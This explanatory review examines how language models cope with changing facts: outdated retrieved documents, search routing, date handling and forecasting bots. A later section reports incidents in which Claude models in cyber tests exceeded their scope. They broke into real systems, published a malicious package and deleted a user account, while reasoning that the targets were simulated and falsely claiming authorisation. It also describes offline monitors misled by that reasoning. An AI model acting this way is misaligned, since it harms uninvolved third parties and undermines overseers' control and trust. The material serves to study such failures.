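Better routing would keep most of the benefit with fewer searches. One simple rule would be to search before denying that an event happened or replying that there isn't enough information. Few answers are of either kind, so the rule would add few searches. It would have triggered a search before ChatGPT's denial. It would also have raised Mistral Small's search rate on the news questions from 20% to about 68%, because without searching, the model declined to answer 90 of the 191 usable questions. The rule wouldn't help with a question like "Who is the president of Venezuela?", which a model can answer wrongly without denying anything. For those questions, the router would need a rough estimate of how often such facts change.

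A chatbot that doesn't search can at least date its answer. It could have replied that Maduro was president as of September 2024 and that it hadn't checked since. The date makes an outdated answer less harmful, which weakens the case for searching. If it cut the harm from 100 to 20, the original threshold for searching would rise from 1% to 5%.

The Tow Center called Perplexity's reply technically accurate because it said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, since the date would have to apply to the whole answer. The reply also stated flatly, with no date, that there had been no invasion, and it told the user that contrary reports were probably misinformation.

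Models are also unreliable about their own cutoffs, so the developer should supply the date. Some already do. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes prompt templates for several open models, including Llama, that print the knowledge cutoff next to today's date. The template for the Llama models it tested gives December 2023. Meta states the same month for Llama-3.3-70B, but the model's knowledge in FinDendro ended about two and a half years earlier. A developer who wants accurate dates would have to measure where the model's knowledge ends.

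### News tests later in 2026

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about claims it was investigating and recorded 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini 2.5 models said an AI-generated picture of Earth was a real photo from the Artemis II Moon mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT and others mistook a video of a September 2025 march in Britain for one of a march in May 2026.

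The charity repeated questions after publishing its fact checks, when the right answers were available online. Both Gemini 2.5 models still called the Artemis picture real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for the march. After an article about Zohran Mamdani, Grok wrongly stated that he was not the mayor of New York. This error is the closest parallel to the Maduro case. The others mostly involved pictures and videos, where a chatbot can fail even if it searches.

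OpenAI and Google objected to the tests because Full Fact used programming interfaces and older models. The objection is partly valid, since a model accessed through a programming interface may lack the consumer app's search tools and instructions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was not an old model. The count of 39 errors also can't be treated as an error rate, especially since the tests used claims that were already misleading people.

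Results from other 2026 tests look very different. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is compatible with scores above 90% on the BBC questions, because a long answer makes many claims and any of them can be wrong. If answers make ten separate claims, each 96% likely to be right, about a third of the answers will contain an error.

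Two days after Full Fact's analysis, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test that asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots rejected most of the stories and did better than search engines. But a chatbot that denied everything missing from its training data would pass this test easily, and it would also deny that US forces had captured Maduro.

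Suzgun and colleagues tested the same chatbots on questions about real news, with and without a false detail added. With the false detail, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, and it accepted the detail 64% of the time. Training a chatbot to trust its users more would therefore fix the Maduro error but make the chatbot accept more false details. A model working from memory can rate a false story and a surprising true one as equally unlikely, so it has to search to tell them apart.

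## Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

Searching helps a chatbot only if it finds something current. Old pages stay online for years, and a model that retrieves one can abandon an answer it already had right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often this happens. "Poisoning" usually means that an attacker plants false text for a model to find, but here it refers to documents that nobody planted and that were correct when written.

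One of their examples comes from American law. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, a court reviewing a federal agency's rule first checked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court then had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency, even if it would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024, and courts now have to use their own judgment. A legal memo explaining the two steps is therefore still a good guide to a case decided in 2023, but it would mislead a reader about one decided in 2025.

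Ahmed and colleagues call this temporal applicability: whether a document still applies at the time the question is about. It can differ between sentences of one document. The Supreme Court did not overturn its earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful, so the memo's list of those rulings may still be right while its advice on method is out of date.

### Counting only the answers a document spoils

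The benchmark contains 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official position changed. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In one medical case, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, and the guidance later changed. Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the old answer, and a short document supporting each answer.

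An error counts as poisoning only if the model answered the same question correctly without a document. Otherwise, the researchers would also be counting models that had never learned of the change. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (1/|*E*|) × Σ [answer with the outdated document ≠ current answer], summed over the questions in *E*

Here *E* is the set of questions the model answers correctly by itself, and |*E*| is the number of questions in it. The bracket is 1 if the model loses the correct answer and 0 if it keeps it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself, so only those 56 count towards *P*. In one version of the test, outdated documents overturned 37 of those answers, so *P* was 37/56, or 66%.

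To check whether added text distracts models even when it is current, the researchers gave six open models the current documents in the same format. No correct medical answer became wrong, so the errors seen with outdated documents came from their outdated content.

### How many answers the models lost

In the mildest version, the prompt contained one sentence from the outdated source, labelled with its year, and no instruction about how to use it. Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge raised the losses to 66% and 75%.

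The higher figures partly reflect instruction-following, since the models were told to prefer the document. The risk is still real, because a developer might well give that instruction to keep answers tied to the company's own files. But the 30% and 37% figures are better evidence that models rely too readily on outdated text.

With the instruction to follow the document, and a header that called it the most current one, the rates varied widely by subject:

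| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models weren't reliably safer, and in medicine they did worse than smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, had the same weakness. In a June 2026 stress test, outdated documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. They overturned only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small. The paper doesn't explain why medicine is so much worse.

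The same tendency to follow documents makes retrieval useful. With current documents, the six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, and they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without documents. Gemini 3 had the opposite problem when it dismissed true news as fake. Both problems arise when a model's weights conflict with its context.

A high poisoning rate therefore doesn't mean that a model is better off without documents. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the medical questions correctly by itself, about 99% with a current document, and about 22% with an outdated one and the instruction to follow it. If a share *r* of the retrieved documents is current, retrieval helps when

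0.99*r* + 0.22(1 − *r*) > 0.64, which gives *r* > 55%

Now suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly by itself, always follows current documents, and loses 89% of its correct answers to outdated ones, as GPT-5.5 did in medicine. Retrieval then helps only if at least about 94% of the documents are current. As models answer more questions correctly by themselves, outdated documents can overturn more correct answers. This applies only to questions whose official answer has changed, and on most subjects an old document does no harm.

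### The same document at two dates

The poisoning test can't show whether a model uses the date, because the current and outdated documents recommend different things. The researchers therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources made clear when the old rule ended. They gave each model the same old document and the same question twice, changing only the stated date of the question from one before the rule ended to one after. Each time, the model chose between the old answer and the new one.

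The applicability gap measures how much the change of date matters:

*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(superseded)

*R* is the share of questions for which the model gives the old answer. The gap, *G*, is *R* while the document still applies minus *R* after it stops applying. An ideal model would follow the *Chevron* memo for 2023 and ignore it for 2025, and doing the same for every document would give *G* = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always follows old documents has a gap of 0, as does one that never follows them.

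In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. These are the gaps:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases when given dates alone, but in all 50 when the prompt stated the end date.

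Ahmed and colleagues correctly conclude that large models can apply a clear rule about validity but don't reliably work one out from dates. Part of that failure may be due to missing knowledge rather than poor use of dates. A two-year-old memo isn't necessarily out of date, so when the prompt gives only dates, a model has no basis for rejecting the memo unless it learned in training when the law changed. Llama 3.1 couldn't have learned that *Chevron* was overturned, because its training data ends in December 2023. The gap also isn't limited, as the poisoning rate is, to questions for which the model could already give the current answer.

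The version with an end date is also easier than real use, because the model had only two answers to choose from and could reject the old one and pick the other. A lawyer's assistant that learned only that *Chevron* ended in June 2024 would still have to find out what replaced it.

### What happens inside the models

The researchers also tested up to 20 questions for which a large model already switched answers correctly. In the prompt with the later date, they replaced the model's internal representation of that date with its representation of the earlier date, copied from the other prompt. This moved Llama 3.1 70B's preference back towards the old answer by 7.82 logits, which multiplies that answer's odds by about 2,500. Replacing the representation of the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

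The size of that shift is less impressive than it sounds, because only the date differed between the two prompts, and copying its representation at the very start of processing is nearly the same as editing the prompt. Tracing the date's influence through the model is more informative. By layer 39, about 75% of the effect in Llama had reached the point where the model produces its answer. Attention heads did much of the early processing, and the same heads also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number passes a threshold.

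This helps explain why a stated end date works so well. It turns a question about law or medicine into a comparison of two dates, which large models already do well. It isn't clear from the experiment how to make a model look for the end date when nobody supplies it.

A model may follow a document even when it doubts it. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 7B labelled 86 of 87 current medical recommendations as current and 76 of 87 old ones as uncertain. But when told to follow the documents, it lost 36 of the 49 correct answers for which it had labelled the old recommendation uncertain. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 situations in which an assistant's stored memories go out of date, also found that models can recognise an outdated memory and still fail to apply the updated belief.

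### Putting newer documents first

If models believe what they read, one remedy is to give them better documents. Reranking by date reorders search results so that newer ones come first. Ahmed and colleagues tested a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions that one rule replaces another

Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, reranking reduced error rates for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, to between 53% and 61%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones because, judging by the number of stored results, they cover all 187 law and medical questions, including those the models would have got wrong anyway.

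One reason for the small gain may be how the formula measures recency, which runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. In a collection covering 1984 to 2024, a memo from 2022 scores 0.95 and one from 2024 scores 1. The formula multiplies recency by 0.5, so the newer memo has an advantage of only 0.025. The older memo still ranks first if its similarity to the question is more than 0.05 higher, unless the newer memo gets the bonus for mentioning a replacement.

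Giving dates more weight would help with that, but it would also make wrong dates more harmful. Reranking made little difference without dates, and with incorrect dates it never chose the current document. Web pages often carry misleading dates, for example when a site republishes an old article. Models can also favour a passage just because its date is recent. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages, and the models ranking them moved the apparently newer ones up.

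Even when every document is dated correctly, the newest one isn't always the right one to use. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without a judge's approval, although a judge was available. The officer needed that approval at the time, but since 24 August 2017 police have been able to order such samples themselves. An assistant that applied the current law would therefore wrongly call the order lawful.

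### Stating when a rule applied

Prior and colleagues selected documents by period of validity instead of recency. Their system reads the date of the events from the question and searches only the versions of the law that were in force on that date. They tested it on 312 questions about German statutes.

For legal changes after their knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the correct conclusion in 83% to 87% of cases with this filter, compared with 47% to 63% with web search. For questions that needed one older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 was right in about 80% of cases with the filter and 64% with web search. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right conclusion by luck. On the post-cutoff questions, the legal reasoning earned full marks in only about half of the answers with the filter, and in 17% or fewer of those with web search.

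Stated periods look much more effective than reranking, although nobody has compared the two on the same task. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the models had to apply the period themselves, and the smaller ones did so poorly. The German system applies the period in ordinary code before the model sees any text, so it should also help weaker models.

Both methods need someone to supply the periods. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of old statutes that a computer can read, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. A single publication date isn't enough, because a law can be published months before it takes effect. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, therefore separates the time when a rule has legal effect from the time when the official system recorded it. For *Chevron*, a database should record 28 June 2024 as the end of the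 doctrine, even if an editor entered it a week later. It should also record that the earlier rulings still stand.

Most documents have no editor to do this. An agent could do some of the work by checking, whenever it stores a new fact, which old facts the new one makes outdated. *STALE* reports that a memory system built this way performed substantially better on its tests. *StaleBench* (2026) lists several existing systems with similar features, including Zep, which records when a stored fact stopped being valid. This check works best when the new fact refers explicitly to the old one. A court that overrules a case normally names it, but a new medical guideline may recommend something different without mentioning the old advice.

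### When old and new sources appear together

Ahmed and colleagues' documents were very artificial search results. Each was a single sentence in a prompt that gave no reasons for its recommendation, and in the main experiments no other source contradicted it. A longer document might contain clues that it was old, or it might be more persuasive. The poisoning rates therefore don't show how often outdated pages mislead people who use ordinary search products.

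Outdated documents can mislead a model even when it also has a current source. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that adding outdated passages to current ones lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models by at least 20%, even though the prompts included the dates and told the models to prefer the newest information.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of the old statement. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. When the only relevant statement was the current one, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped an irrelevant statement for an outdated one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3 14B. In every error, the model gave the outdated answer.

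The updates in that test were invented. One named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, after an earlier statement had correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. The outdated statement therefore often agreed with the model's weights, whereas in Ahmed and colleagues' test the weights held the current answer. A model that always favored its weights or always favored its context would fail one of these tests.

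### Agents that choose their own pages

Agents that search for themselves can open several pages and compare them. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with live web search on 225 facts that changed after February 2026. When it answered a plain question, it was correct 93.5% of the time. This is far better than the poisoning rates suggest, although many of these facts are simple, such as which club a footballer plays for.

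Luna often answered from the short extracts in the search results, and it opened no page in 53.6% of the tests. In one test, dated 8 August 2026, it had to check whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

In a controlled version that gave seven model set-ups the same saved search results, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Some of this difference may come from weaker models opening fewer pages. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, accepted 14 when it had to choose from search results, and never opened a page in those cases. It accepted none when the researchers put the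 right page in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49, so reading the page isn't always enough.

Conflicting pages cause more errors on harder questions. Hu and colleagues took questions that search agents had answered wrongly and gave the model only the pages containing the answer. When it answered correctly, they added the other search results and ran it again. Failures on this second run were the largest source of error for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the newest page wouldn't solve this, because a newer page may answer a slightly different question, such as what the US record is when the user wanted the world record.

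Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi's *BlindToChange* (2026) tested agents on requests for recommendations that a recent death had made out of date, such as a list of people to invite to write a foreword. Most failures, by contrast, came from never checking whether the person was still alive, and few came from ignoring an update the agent had found.

An agent that opens the right page may still receive an old copy of it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages online, changed them, and asked AI services about them between September and November 2026. The search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, so answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. The answers didn't show how old the copy was, so a user couldn't tell that the page had changed.

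## Cyber tests in which Claude called the real internet simulated

An agent can be misled about the world by an old web page, but it can also be wrong about where it is and what its actions do. In 2026, such mistakes harmed real organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew much of the first report's explanation.

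The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure what a model could do if an attacker used it, so it switches off the safeguards that normally block such work. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The internet was accessible because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

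The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### What the models did

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet early in a run of about 1,880 actions. It spent most of the run trying to open an account on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software, so that it could publish a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

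Throughout the run, Mythos 5 asserted that its surroundings were simulated. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then it concluded that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, a mistake similar to Gemini 3 treating news as fiction. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

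An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real. The exercise had shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model got online while looking for it. It found genuine security certificates, but also replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, took neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets, and broke into one. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

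Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. After failing to get the flag from the intended machine, it found the company's website. Its reasoning described the site and its users as real, but it attacked anyway. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. Four runs attacked the company. In the one Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

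The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping. During the run, it tried to quit seven more times and broke into a third party's system. None of its reasoning passages called the environment simulated, but 87% described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others.

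### Fresh copies and single pieces of evidence

Anthropic's researchers first read the reasoning that the models wrote between actions. But in that reasoning, a model may leave out something that influenced it or give a reason that wasn't the real one. So the researchers also paused the transcripts at many points to ask the model questions, and tested how it judged single pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript.

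For this last test, they gave separate copies of Mythos 5 one tool result at a time and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of them that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not commented either way on the other 27%.

The 1% represents only three cases. Three out of 1,880 actions would be about 0.2%, so the percentages apparently cover a subset of around 270 actions. The gap is very large either way, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The fresh copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it. The original model had also just read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which gave it good reason to read an ambiguous sign as part of a simulation. The test shows that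 Mythos 5 could recognise the signs and that something in its context changed how it read them. Researchers could measure how much of that change came from the prompt alone by showing the copies the original prompt along with each result.

The same test on the research model is a fairer comparison because it covered the period when the model was openly debating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system. The model itself had judged that 31% pointed to a real system, 38% pointed to a simulation and 24% was ambiguous, and it had taken no position on the rest. When the researchers reran the whole debate, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its wrong conclusion in the incident was not a fluke.

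### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It said the false statement about internet access had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to believe that real systems were simulated. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

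By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The models may have interpreted evidence in a way that protected their belief that they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September report called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and classed both as misalignment. Anthropic also admitted that it had been wrong to make such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

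The July account also cannot explain Opus 4.7's behaviour as a belief in a simulation, because Opus 4.7 called its target real. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

How much that matters depends on whether its successive decisions are independent. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

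1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If a model's decisions about whether to continue are strongly correlated, then once it continues, it may do so almost indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know how strongly these decisions are correlated.

### Failure to notice

Mythos 5 noticed, at least for a while, that it might not be in a simulation. It raised the possibility that PyPI was real, and shortly after it committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Fresh copies of it also recognised most of the signs that the internet was real. This counts against the most innocent explanation, that the models missed the signs, although Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically and a run this long contains a lot of text to keep track of.

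### Reasoning biased by the task

The acknowledgements became less common as signs of the real internet piled up, falling to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero by the time the model published the package. If evidence had determined those answers, the acknowledgements should have become more common. They rose again to around 40% after the harness replaced the long history with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the model's own accumulated text had been influencing it. However, the first summary had no similar effect.

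Other results point to bias. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it backtracked and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

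Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce made-up explanations, so this is only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had deliberately allowed internet access. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model tried to attack the person who maintains a real software project, after deciding that this person was invented. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 invalid arguments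 that models gave for this conclusion. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. Another, again, was that the date was 2026.

All of the clearly invalid arguments favoured a simulation, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. Their one-sidedness is weaker evidence than the difference between models, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability can't fully explain them.

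The purpose of the bias is harder to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it serves a drive to complete the assigned task. The research model's behavior offers some support. When new instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without that option, clear proof that the internet was real stopped it from attacking those systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

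The model's tendency to continue whatever its recent text has been doing may also contribute. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This tendency could produce much the same arguments even if the model were not especially drawn to the flag.

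### Indifference to the answer

A third possibility is that it made little difference to the models whether their targets were real. To test what drove the models' actions, the researchers changed one element of a transcript and let the model continue. Rates in different rows aren't directly comparable across models because the actions and the number of turns differed.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Continued without it | Continued with it |
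|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning that starts by stating the target is real | 86% (with a neutral start) | 0% |

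The first row is the best evidence that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether the target was real. The extra signs made it much more likely to say that the target might be real (about 88% of reruns, up from 11%), but it attacked just as often. During the incident, it had also said five times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though never just before a harmful action.

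Mythos 5 did not seem completely indifferent to whether the internet was real. In another set of reruns, the latest tool result included a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, and Mythos 5 never continued on its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead, which would be pointless if it didn't distinguish between simulated and real publishing.

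AISI got a more worrying result when its researchers edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 reruns, although when questioned separately it usually answered correctly that this would harm a real person. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 reruns. Anthropic's single line may have worked better because it came immediately before the decision, as the most effective scope reminders did.

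An attack can be reckless even if the attacker thinks the target is probably simulated. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when the questioner asked why it was proceeding. As with a chatbot's decision to search, the chance of being wrong has to be multiplied by the harm and weighed against the benefit. At 5%, the attack makes sense only if the harm is less than 20 times the benefit of continuing, and at 1%, less than 100 times. The benefit here was a flag in an exercise, and the possible harm was a break-in at somebody's company, so the attack was indefensible even by the model's own estimate, honest or not.

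For Mythos 5, the results best fit a combination of biased reasoning, which explains why its stated doubts faded, and recklessness, which explains why it carried on while it still had them. The research model looks more biased than indifferent, because evidence about reality affected its actions. Opus 4.7 mostly neglected a different question, whether anyone had given it permission, and raised it in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked directly, it claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers, but when asked who had granted it, it always conceded that it had none. It needed to ask itself that question before acting.

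### Replications in simulated environments

Anthropic then built simulated exercises in which a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor played the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

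Mythos 5 was an outlier, but models didn't improve steadily with each release. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models. In a second scenario, models had to cross a boundary of their sandbox (the closed environment in which they work) to finish ordinary programming tasks. Here the newer models did do best. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to try, although by its own figures Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs.

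In every harmful run of the first scenario, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. This time the models were right that nobody could be harmed, so the test can't show how often they would attack a real target that they mistook for a fake one.

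In AISI's simulated tests, which covered 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. The rates were much lower for the newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs, so the problem isn't confined to Claude. These figures must differ from Anthropic's partly because Anthropic also counted steps such as faking an identity.

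The newer models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may be more likely to attack, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may hold back. Neither behaviour shows how the model would act if it thought everything was real.

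Anthropic has also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its own transcripts. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings from this investigation. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document and is based on that report alone.

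### Training a model to accept failure

Training may have encouraged the models to assume they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so the assumption is often correct during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application wasn't real. But this became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

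One remedy is to train on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

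In a later experiment, the researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of alignment environments. They ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and had another model grade biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with the broader training. This is good evidence that the training reduces the bias, at least in simulations. The experiment doesn't show how much the training would have reduced attacks on real systems, and some individual runs still scored badly.

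Monitoring is a less dependable remedy if the monitor reads the model's justifications. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

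Changing the prompt takes much less work. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to list what is in and out of scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the environment, the statement that the model has no access becomes false, and a model that believes the statement will look for some other explanation of what it sees. The instruction not to access the internet still applies when the connection is open.

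## Forecasting tournaments on current events

The Claude models in the cyber tests drew the wrong conclusion about where they were, despite plenty of evidence. In forecasting tournaments, models weigh evidence about what governments, companies and voters will do next, and the best systems now do about as well as the best people. This is the strongest evidence that LLM agents can follow a changing world.

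The most careful comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that has run tournaments for AI systems ("bots") since 2024. In early 2026, it asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (it was) and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. No model could have learned the answers in training, because the events hadn't happened yet.

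### How a forecasting system works

Metaculus runs 65 fairly simple bots of its own, which share a prompt and differ mainly in the model they use. A typical bot first searches for news about the question. Its harness then gives the model a summary of that news, the exact rules for deciding the outcome, today's date, and a statement that the event hasn't happened yet. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It is also instructed to give extra weight to the status quo. The bot does this five times and submits a combination of the forecasts.

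In this design, the harness always searches and supplies the date, so the model avoids two decisions that went wrong in earlier cases. The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture had to decide whether to search, and Gemini 3 had to work out what year it was.

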